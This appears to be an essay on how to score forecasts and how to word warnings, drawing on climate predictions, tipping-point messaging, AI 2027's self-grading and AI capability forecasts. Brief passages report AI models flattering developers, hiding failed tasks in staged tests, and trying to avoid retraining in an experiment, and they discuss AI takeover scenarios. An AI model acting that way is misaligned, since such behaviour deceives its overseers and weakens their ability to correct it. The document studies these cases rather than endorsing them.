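Scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free when less than one million square kilometres of sea ice remains in September, when ice cover is smallest. In 2007 the oceanographer Wieslaw Maslowski told a scientific meeting that this could happen by 2013. In 2012 Peter Wadhams, a Cambridge professor who studied sea ice, predicted it for 2015 or 2016.

The ice did shrink to a record low of about 3.4 million square kilometres in 2012. But it covered more than 5 million in September 2013 and a little over 4 million in 2016, and no year up to 2025 broke the 2012 record.

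Greenhouse gases rose about as expected, so the mistake was in the theory. The early dates relied heavily on extending a steep recent decline in ice volume. That decline included natural swings. Thin ice also insulates the sea less than thick ice does, so it grows back faster in winter, which counteracts the decline.

Other forecasts erred in the opposite direction. Julienne Stroeve and colleagues reported in 2007 that the ice was shrinking faster than in nearly all of the climate models prepared for that year's IPCC report. Selective quotation can therefore support a sceptic's claim that scientists exaggerate (using only Maslowski and Wadhams) or an activist's claim that they are too cautious (using only the models). A fair assessment includes every forecast that meets a rule written in advance, as Hausfather and colleagues did in their literature search. In 2021 the IPCC judged that the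 Arctic was likely to be ice-free in at least one September before 2050. The failure of the earlier dates does little to weaken that forecast.

### Forecasts that people prevent

A forecast can also fail because people believe it. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a suicidal prophecy, though the more common name now is a self-defeating forecast. A warning that a bridge will collapse succeeds if engineers close the bridge and repair it, but a scorer who checked only whether the bridge had collapsed by the forecast date would count the warning as a mistake.

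Anyone whose predicted disaster did not arrive can say that people heeded the warning. A scorer can check this claim by following the steps between the warning and the outcome. People must have acted before the forecast date, and their action must have changed the supposed cause of the harm by enough to matter. With ozone, for example, governments phased out the chemicals that deplete it under the Montreal Protocol, and scientists measured the fall in their concentration. Hansen's forecast of halocarbons was too high partly because of the same agreement, although governments had adopted it in response to the ozone warning rather than his.

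This defence is weak in Ehrlich's case. He had said no crash programme could prevent the famines, so if one did, he was wrong. India had also imported thousands of tonnes of the new wheat seed in 1966, two years before the book came out. The defence fails for the Arctic dates too, because nobody cut emissions in time to have saved the ice by 2013.

Comparing people who acted on a warning with people who didn't helps to score it. Before 2000, programmers warned that computers which stored years as two digits would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Suppose 900 of 1,000 companies repaired their systems and 100 did not. If 60 of those 100 had serious failures, the warning was right and the repairs prevented hundreds more, but if only two did, most of the money spent on repairs was wasted.

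Some countries that spent much less on Y2K repairs, such as Italy and South Korea, also had few problems, which suggests that the warnings were exaggerated. But these countries may have depended less on old computers, and they used software that American companies had already repaired. Companies that skip repairs may likewise be the ones with the least to fear. The comparison is therefore useful evidence, but not conclusive on its own.

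In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made clear in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments stop development in 2027, nobody should count the absence of superintelligence as a forecasting error. It is less clear how to score the forecasts if one company pauses for a month, as OpenAI might after an accident, while the others carry on. The forecasters would do well to say now how long a pause, and at how many companies, would void the forecasts.

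### Scoring AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over its own development during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had written a similar story in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that a reader who missed the date could mistake the earlier story for a somewhat garbled but reasonable history. This praise can't serve as a score, because nobody had written down what would make the history unreasonable.

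A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the authors chose what they considered most likely for the main developments, but had to invent details they knew were unlikely. He remembers giving the AI's particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. A scorer should therefore test the main claims and ignore most of the invented details.

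In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They assessed both measurable quantities and descriptions of what AI companies and their products would be like. Some of the results are below.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rises from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
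| Leading company's annual revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI was worth that much by October |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| AI agents struggle to win widespread use as personal assistants | Correct |
| No more unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 | Disputed, because of Grok's "MechaHitler" episode |

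They concluded that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed and that most of the descriptions were on schedule. The 65 per cent figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within each category first. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. Both ways of averaging are defensible, but the authors chose between them after seeing the results.

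The choice of baseline mattered even more. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was at 104 per cent of the speed in a typical run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but only 66 per cent of the speed on the graph they had originally shown readers, which contained an error. The first figure is a better test of the model, but the forecast as readers saw it should be scored at 66 per cent.

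Lifland and Kokotajlo then used the 65 per cent figure to revise their dates. The start of 2027 was about 21 months away when the story came out, and 21 months of predicted progress would take 32 months at 65 per cent of the speed. That moves the start of the takeover of AI research from the start of 2027 to late 2027, and its end from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they arrived at a period from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

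Multiplying every date by the same factor differs from the climate correction, in which Hausfather and colleagues replaced an assumed input with a measured one. It can make almost any forecast of growth fit, even one whose theory is wrong. The closest equivalent to climate forcing is the computing power that companies use, and most measures of it grew about as fast as the scenario predicted. The weak result on the programming test therefore probably reflects an error about what developers could achieve with the computers they had, not only about how many they would have. However, the largest training run may have been smaller than the scenario predicted for that date, and outsiders can't easily check its size.

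By July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate of the pace of progress to about 75 per cent of the scenario's, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90 per cent. Revenue was higher than in the scenario. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the scenario's leading company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

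### Dates that move

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had pushed back its predicted date for the end of the world. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that the articles had compared a mode with medians. The year 2027 was roughly the forecasters' most likely year, while the newer dates were those by which they thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the forecast event would have happened.

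A forecast's most likely year and its median year can be far apart. If someone gives AI a 20 per cent chance of reaching some level in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 8 per cent in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is in 2030. A newspaper that learned of the first figure and later of the second would report a three-year delay, though the forecast had not changed.

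The authors had also changed their forecasts, but by less than the headlines implied. The table shows their median dates for AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

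The forecast dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August his median was November 2027. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. It gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

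Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they learn something new, but it should be hard to guess which way the next revision will go. If a forecaster keeps moving to earlier dates, they should have chosen an earlier one to begin with. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of five in a row towards earlier dates would have been about 3 per cent. He seems to have been adjusting too slowly. Since then his dates have moved in both directions.

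The November revision relied mainly on METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up that large by then. If the estimate is right, the model failed a test, even though it erred on the side of caution. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge the failure but could not reach strong conclusions about its cause.

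One of the new methods was to keep only the model runs that matched the surprising estimate. In those runs, the median date for superhuman AI researchers was February 2027. But this method relies on the model's most unusual runs, which nobody has tested against anything else. Simpler methods, which extend recent trends, gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

Frequent revision makes scoring harder, because a forecaster can look good by switching to the right answer just before the event. Scoring every forecast for as long as it stood corrects for this. If AI reaches the level in the table in late 2027, the date Kokotajlo forecast in January 2026 will have been about three years too late, whatever he was forecasting by November. If AI has not reached that level by 2032, his January forecast will have been better than his November one.

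### What other forecasters expected

Several groups have published AI forecasts that people can now score, and most underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts on 172 questions about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts had each assigned to the actual results of four AI tests.

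| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the four likelihood ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the four results aren't independent, because the same general progress in language models improved all of them. Someone who underestimated that progress would get all four wrong, so the evidence is much weaker than 65 to 1.

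The experts also did worse than the superforecasters on carbon capture. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual in either group did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

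*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, in which superforecasters and AI experts also underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. The review recommends regular tournaments on questions that resolve within six months to two years, so that people can learn which kinds of forecaster to trust.

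Todd's own forecast was too low, and the error grew quickly. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. AI scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

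Forecasters also overestimated some progress. In a 2025 survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, the typical respondent expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, but the best actual score was 81 per cent. Todd finds that the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

### Two men and the Olympiad

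Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent much of 2021 arguing about whether AI progress would be gradual. They looked for a prediction they disagreed on and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms. Christiano gave AI less than an 8 per cent chance of winning gold in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent.

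In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and a Google system both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's account of the test conditions, which included two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet access. Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

The two had worked out the stakes in advance using the likelihood ratio. Treating the forecasts as exactly 8 and 16 per cent, a gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view. That is one bit of evidence, where a bit is a doubling of the odds:

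log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained far less, because both men thought that was likely:

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13

If this were the only evidence, a reader who began by trusting Christiano and Yudkowsky equally should now give Yudkowsky two thirds of their trust. That is a modest change for a bet that people discussed for three years. Both men also did poorly on the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. It is the square of the gap between the probability and the result, where an event that happened counts as 1, so lower is better. Christiano scored 0.85 and Yudkowsky 0.71, while someone who knew nothing and said 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

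The 2025 results favoured Christiano on a second prediction. He had given AI less than a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem in any of the four years, with a rule for choosing which problem counted as hardest. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's system solved the problem chosen by that rule in 2025. He had written beforehand that a gold medal without the hardest problem should change his mind less.

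He had also said that if AI won, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and of a very fast takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. But he warned that the result would be little evidence about the deeper disagreement. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, and little money had gone into the field, so there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. By the time the bet ended, one commenter had lost track of which theories it was meant to test.

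### Whether accuracy on capabilities is evidence about catastrophe

The chance of an AI catastrophe is the chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause one, multiplied by the chance that it then does. Scores on mathematics and programming tests are mostly evidence about the first. In the institute's later debate, the concerned participants gave catastrophe by 2100 a median probability of 20 per cent, and the sceptics gave it 0.12 per cent. Those figures would follow if, for example, the concerned group thought powerful AI was 80 per cent likely and had a 25 per cent chance of then causing a catastrophe, while the sceptics put these chances at 10 per cent and 1.2 per cent. If powerful AI became certain, the concerned group's estimate would rise to 25 per cent and the sceptics' would rise tenfold to 1.2 per cent, so the groups would still differ by a factor of about 20.

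A good record of forecasting AI capabilities is strong evidence against reassurances that depend on AI improving slowly. Anyone who was calm about AI in 2022 because an Olympiad gold seemed decades away no longer has that reason. The record doesn't weaken the case for calm for someone who expected fast progress but thought developers would keep AI under control.

The institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions with their estimates of existential risk and found correlations close to zero. The more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly and many were not about AI, so noise could hide a real link between judgement and worry. But neither side can now claim that the tournament's best forecasters support it.

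Even forecasts about very advanced AI may not cover every step in an argument for AI risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the 2025 survey as a way to track a worldview in which automated research leads to a surge in capabilities and then to various dangers. The survey's results so far concern the start of that sequence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a similar objection to the November forecasts. Faster AI research is evidence that AI will automate AI research, but many sceptics already accept that. They doubt that AI will then surpass experts in every field, because they think this will need data from outside AI research that takes time to collect. Evidence about the first step can't settle that dispute, and it bears even less on whether catastrophe would follow.

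The predictions in *AI 2027* most closely related to the danger are about how AI behaves. In its scenario, a model flatters its developers and, in staged tests, hides evidence that it has failed at a task. Real models have done similar things, but people who expect developers to fix such problems also expected to see them, so this success hardly favours *AI 2027* over their view. *AI 2027* also predicted that extreme incidents would stop. That prediction was riskier, and the MechaHitler episode puts it in doubt. If it failed, there was more trouble than *AI 2027* predicted, at least in that year.

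Claims about catastrophe itself are still often too vague to score. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano, who had long defended gradual progress, said in November 2026 that the world was on pace for a potential takeover by AI within six to 12 months. If no takeover has happened by November 2027, people could still say the warning was right because the takeover was only "potential". People could score the warning if it included a probability for each date and a description of what researchers should see by the spring if it is correct.

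## Announcing a threshold to the public and to governments

People can act on a warning that is too vague to check against what happens, and they can ignore a precise one. Climate scientists have argued for two decades about whether telling the public that a threshold is near helps, and warnings about AI can be misunderstood in many of the same ways as warnings about the climate.

James Hansen began speaking of climate tipping points in a 2005 lecture, five years after Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* had made the phrase popular. He later told a state regulator that the emissions from a single coal plant in Iowa could push ice sheets past a tipping point. Kopp and colleagues write that the phrase spread through talks, editorials and news stories before it became a scientific concept, and that the researchers who adopted it openly hoped to change policy. It is therefore fair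 to judge the phrase partly by whether it changes policy.

### The case against the phrase

One complaint is that "tipping point" now covers too much. Researchers have applied it to the Atlantic circulation, electric cars, migration and food waste. In December 2023 the head of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, warned that pressure on fossil fuels might reach "a tipping point with irreversible consequences", an outcome that many of the climate negotiators he was worried about would have welcomed.

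Kopp and colleagues also doubt that alarm leads to action. People tend to act on threats that seem certain, nearby and imminent, and democracies tend to change policy after a visible disaster. New York, for example, spent heavily on protection after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The collapse of an ice sheet has no single moment like this. "We're never going to stand up and say, 'Today is the day,'" Kopp told Grist, an environmental magazine.

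Another objection is that uncertain thresholds are little use for setting targets. If scientists knew that ice sheets would collapse at exactly 1.50 °C of warming, governments might be justified in taking extreme measures to stop at 1.49 °C, such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 1.4 to 8.0 °C, the chance that it lies between 1.49 and 1.50 °C is about 1 in 660. Kopp and colleagues are right that such a small chance can't justify emergency measures. They go too far if they mean that an uncertain threshold can't inform a target at all, because a town that knows only a range for its lake's threshold can still choose a limit to match the risk it will accept.

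The last worry Kopp and his co-authors raise is about what happens when people mistake a policy limit for a physical threshold. The design company Vizzuality, summarizing a major October 2025 report on tipping points, wrote in *2025 Global Tipping Points Report released. Here's a summary* (2025) that "1.5°C is not a target, it's a threshold". But 1.5 °C is a target, not a physical threshold. Someone who believes Vizzuality's version may see no point in cutting emissions once warming has passed 1.5 °C. They may also stop trusting scientists when they see that nothing dramatic happened that day. Elisabeth Gilmore, one of Kopp's co-authors, gives a better summary in Golugula (2024), *Scientists Question the Use of "Tipping Point" Metaphor in Climate Change Discussions*: "1.45°C is bad, and 1.55°C is worse."

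Kopp and colleagues present several of these points as hypotheses. They think the evidence of confusion is already strong, but they have not shown that the phrase makes people fatalistic or that passing 1.5 °C quietly will damage trust. The effect on trust will be hard to test because there will be no agreed day on which the world passes 1.5 °C. The year 2024 was about 1.55 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century, but the target refers to an average over many years. Researchers could still survey the same people every year about their trust in climate scientists, and check whether those who think 1.5 °C is a physical threshold lose more trust.

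### What the defenders say

Tim Lenton, who led the 2008 paper that made "tipping elements" a standard term in climate science, told Grist that the critique misrepresented efforts to clarify the concept. He feared readers would conclude that tipping points don't exist, and said that in his experience the phrase helps people understand the risks. That experience is relevant, but it is one person's impression of his own audiences. Kopp and colleagues do not deny the underlying dangers, and say a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation would be of grave concern.

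Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, including Lenton, concede more in a longer defence, *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*. They would reserve the term "tipping point" for changes that feed on themselves, have a threshold and persist. This excludes the adoption of smartphones, which was quick but had no sharp threshold. They also agree with critics that a claim such as "the Amazon will tip when 40 per cent of it is gone" is too simple. Depending on the combination of heat, rainfall and fire, the forest might survive the loss of half its trees or collapse after losing a fifth.

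Abrams and colleagues argue that this complexity makes caution more important, since a level of deforestation that is safe today may be dangerous in a hotter climate. That is a good reason for governments to leave a safety margin, but it doesn't show that the public needs to hear the words "tipping point", which is the point in dispute.

The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, written by more than 150 authors, shows how hard it is to announce a threshold well. An excerpt that the Global Challenges Foundation chose for its website states that warming will soon exceed 1.5 °C and that this "puts humanity in the danger zone". "Zone" is a better word than "edge" because a zone covers a range of temperatures. But starting the zone at 1.5 °C, which is a policy target, encourages the confusion that Kopp and colleagues describe.

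The wording on coral reefs is more careful. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* says that warming has crossed the "central estimate" of the reefs' threshold, 1.2 °C. Readers who know the term will understand that the real threshold may be higher. Most newspapers dropped the qualification and reported that the world had reached its first climate tipping point.

In *To tip or not to tip*, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) suspect that their own field's emphasis on abruptness has led people to expect disaster as soon as a threshold is crossed, and to divide climate change into "safe" and "catastrophic". Crossing a threshold without immediate disaster would prove little, because a brief crossing need not tip a system (Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox, *ESD Ideas*, 2025). But this explanation will convince people only if they hear it before the threshold is crossed.

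In the 1970s, catastrophe theory, a mathematical account of sudden change, became fashionable in fields from biology to linguistics. Critics found that many of the applications had little justification, and the theory fell out of favour. Börner and Dijkstra fear that the same will happen to tipping points if researchers don't define them better.

Others would change the vocabulary. *Is Climate Overshoot the New Tipping Points?*, a post on the University of Hamburg's Climate Matters blog, suggests that some researchers are retreating to overshoot, a better-defined idea that means temporarily exceeding a temperature limit. Kopp and colleagues favor "potential surprises", a term that avoids false precision but is too vague for any observation to count against it.

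### Testing the message

*Public perceptions of climate tipping points* (Bellamy, 2023) describes a study of 404 people who went to see the 2004 film *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which the Atlantic circulation shuts down and much of the northern hemisphere freezes within days. They came out more concerned about climate change, but less inclined to think that abrupt changes were likely or close.

In the summer of 2020, psychologists in Germany ran a proper experiment, which Kopp and colleagues cite. They divided 381 people at random into four groups:

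- one read that warming would bring continuous change, and saw a graph with a straight line
- one read that abrupt changes would begin once warming passed certain thresholds, and saw a graph that curved upwards
- one read only some basic facts about climate change
- one read nothing.

The people who read about thresholds thought abrupt changes were more likely, rating the likelihood at 5.6 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.8 in the straight-line group. But they were no more worried about climate change than the other participants, and they didn't think it less controllable or feel less able to do something about it. Participants could also promise part of a possible €50 prize to an environmental organisation. Both groups that saw a graph promised about €7 more than the group that read nothing, and it made no difference which graph they had seen.

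This result supports neither the hope that talk of thresholds will rouse the public nor the fear that it will paralyse them. But with about 95 people in each group, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Most of the participants were also already worried about the climate. The "threshold" graph showed smooth exponential growth, which has no threshold, and the text didn't name an ice sheet, forest or date.

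A later experiment in Norway did find a small effect. In *Missing the (tipping) point*, Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024) compared information about tipping points with general information about climate change. The information about tipping points raised people's sense of risk slightly more, but both effects were very small. Only 13 per cent of the Norwegians surveyed could name an example or a characteristic of a climate tipping point.

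Critics of the phrase "tipping point" often cite Bellamy's survey of 1,773 British adults, although it was not an experiment. A quarter of respondents had heard of none of the ten tipping points on his list. The best known, at 58 per cent, was the loss of Arctic sea ice, though most scientists no longer regard its loss in summer as a tipping point. Only 20 per cent had heard about the Atlantic circulation.

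Bellamy found that 28.8 per cent of people expected humanity to respond effectively to climate change, but only 20.0 per cent expected an effective response to tipping points. This difference is weaker evidence of fatalism than it looks, because the share who expected an ineffective response rose only from 46.1 to 49.2 per cent. The share who said they didn't know rose more, from 10.7 to 15.7 per cent. Tipping points may also be harder to deal with, which would make lower confidence reasonable. A majority supported each of the six responses that Bellamy listed, from saving energy to reflecting sunlight.

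So neither side has much evidence about how the phrase affects the public. Reading for a few minutes in an online experiment is also a poor model of reading headlines for twenty years.

### A threshold as a reason to cooperate

Governments may react differently from the public, because each has to decide whether to trust the others. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this in 2012 with a game for groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips, ten at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each, to put into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each player 5 cents. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips at the end, each player lost €15.

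Suppose that each player buys 15 chips. Each spends €6, receives €7.50 from the pool and avoids the loss. If one player keeps back a chip to save €1, the pool falls to 149 chips and everyone loses €15, including that player. Players who expect the others to pay therefore have no reason to cheat, and most groups reached the threshold.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and players found out where only after they had paid. Between those values, each extra chip cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player. With the 5-cent payment, the buyer of an expensive chip got back only 20 cents of the €1 it cost, while the group as a whole gained €2. Everyone would have been better off if everyone had bought all 20 of their chips, but each player did better by leaving the expensive ones to the others,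 and cooperation collapsed.

In a third version, the size of the loss was uncertain, ranging from €10 to €20. This did much less damage, since even a €10 loss is a good reason not to save €1.

People who want scientists to announce thresholds can therefore cite this experiment's first result, while those who think uncertain thresholds are useless can cite the second. The collapse in cooperation also depends on the payoffs, since groups did cooperate in the experiments that Lade and colleagues cited in defence of uncertain thresholds.

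Better science might not help until it greatly narrows the range in which the threshold could lie. Halving the range from 100 chips to 50 raises the return on an expensive chip from 20 to 35 cents, which is still less than the chip costs. The buyer breaks even only when the range narrows to about 16 chips. In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found that behaviour differed markedly on either side of a dividing line of this kind.

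Scientists might therefore be tempted to announce falsely that the threshold is exactly 150. The group would then probably reach 150 and escape disaster half the time, which is better than a collapse. But the other half of the time, people who had done everything the scientists asked would suffer the disaster anyway, and they would be unlikely to believe the next announcement.

A penalty can deter cheating without the lie. If everyone else buys all 20 chips, a cheat can expect to gain at most €8, by saving €10 on expensive chips and losing about €2 in return. A €9 fine for buying fewer than 20 would make cheating unprofitable, even though nobody knows where the threshold is. Similarly, AI companies that can't agree on where the danger begins could still keep to a policy limit if breaking it were certain to bring a large enough penalty, and if someone could tell when they had broken it.

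### Twelve years left

In October 2018 the IPCC reported that keeping warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030. Campaigners and newspapers turned this into "twelve years left". But 2030 was a milestone on the way to net zero emissions around 2050, and the report did not predict a sudden change in the climate that year. In 2019 Myles Allen, who helped write the report, asked protesters to stop saying that something bad would happen in 2030.

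Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues made the fullest case against such deadlines in 2019, in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*. They warned that a fixed date could help justify drastic emergency measures as it approached, or cause cynicism or despair when it passed. They wanted the IPCC to challenge the idea of a deadline.

Public deadlines for action on climate change have often expired. In March 2009 Prince Charles said the world had less than 100 months to change before it risked catastrophic climate change. That period ended in July 2017, and two years later he said the next 18 months would be decisive.

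A date can still be useful in a promise. If a government promises to halve its emissions by 2030, voters will know in 2030 whether it has. But someone who presents the date as a point of no return will have nothing sensible to say once it has passed.

A public warning can often describe how much harder delay makes the task, instead of announcing a threshold. Suppose a country emits 100 units a year and has a budget of 1,500 more in total. If it starts now, it can stay within the budget by cutting 3.3 units every year and reaching zero in 30 years. If it waits five years, it has to cut by 5 units a year, and if it waits ten, by 10. After 15 years of waiting, it has used up the whole budget. Describing delay this way gives people a reason to hurry every year, including the year after a missed target.

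### How much false alarms matter

The fear that failed warnings destroy trust comes largely from weather research, which has produced mixed results. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in areas where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate went with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. But JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states and found that the local false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Most respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

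Even if false alarms make people less likely to heed warnings, issuing fewer warnings may not help much. Suppose a weather service that warns readily gives warning of 90 of every 100 tornadoes, but only 60 per cent of people take shelter when warned. It protects 54 per cent of those in danger. A stricter service warns of only 70, and 80 per cent of people take shelter, so it protects about the same share, 56 per cent, while missing three times as many tornadoes.

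Including a probability in a warning may be more useful than slightly reducing the rate of false alarms. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people decided each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice. They were less likely to follow advice that had often been wrong, but a slightly lower rate of false alarms made little difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both their trust in the advice and their decisions.

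People can learn to trust tornado warnings because some come true and survivors remember them. Human extinction would leave no survivors, so those who warn of it can earn trust only by correctly predicting events that would come before it.

### Has anyone cried wolf about AI?

At a conference in December 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Sarah Guo, an investor on the same panel, said that people had once thought the same of trains and electricity. The comparison is weak because many AI experts think that AI could end the world, whereas few if any experts thought that trains or electricity would. Victorian doctors worried that trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead wires after one killed a repairman in public.

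Roose's charge is more serious. Around the same time, a writer who shares the advocates' concerns asked people on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and received none. This was a poor search, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were probably sympathetic.

At least one dated forecast of extinction has failed, although it was about nanotechnology rather than AI. In the late 1990s, when he was about 20, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. The researcher Ben Garfinkel drew attention to this forecast in 2022. Its failure is a reason to give less weight to Yudkowsky's confidence, but it is weak evidence about the many other people who are worried about AI.

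In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It described the delay as an experiment and released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning was about misuse, although critics often cite it as a failed prophecy of doom.

In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10²³ operations, which it said could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released such a model to the public, and many more followed without a catastrophe. The proposal was a policy limit, not a prediction that crossing it would cause a catastrophe. But people who see a line marked "existential risk" and then watch dozens of models cross it safely will feel misled. The 1.5 °C limit has the same problem.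 Advocates can't blame this entirely on careless readers, since they chose where to put the line.

Some advocates exaggerate. When researchers showed in an experiment that a Claude model would sometimes try to avoid retraining, a popular social media account presented the result as a sign that "you and everyone you love might be dead soon". One of the researchers complained that the post implied they had caught the model trying to escape in the wild. Others replied that it had quoted the findings almost word for word. But the post left out that the researchers had set up the situation, which readers needed to know to judge the danger.

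The writer who had asked for failed predictions proposed a fair test. If AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years, by about 2035, it will be reasonable to say that the advocates cried wolf. More advocates should commit to a date in this way, and those who expect such AI later should give their own dates so that critics don't hold them to someone else's.

Researchers have studied how audiences respond to warnings about AI much less than how they respond to climate messages. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read different kinds of headline about AI. Headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction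 distracts the public. The experiments don't show whether warning of a sharp threshold persuades people better than warning of a gradual danger, or what happens to trust when the threshold passes. An experiment comparing those two warnings would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect an effect as small as a tenth of a standard deviation.

### Rewriting a warning

Some advocates think careful wording weakens a warning too much. One argued in reply to the same writer that nobody gets urgent political action by hedging, and that many people will shrug at a 10 per cent chance of extinction. But uncertainty can be expressed in different ways. In experiments with 5,780 people, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range reduced trust in a figure only slightly, while vague verbal hedges reduced it more. "Between two and five years" is therefore likely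 to reduce trust less than "possibly quite soon".

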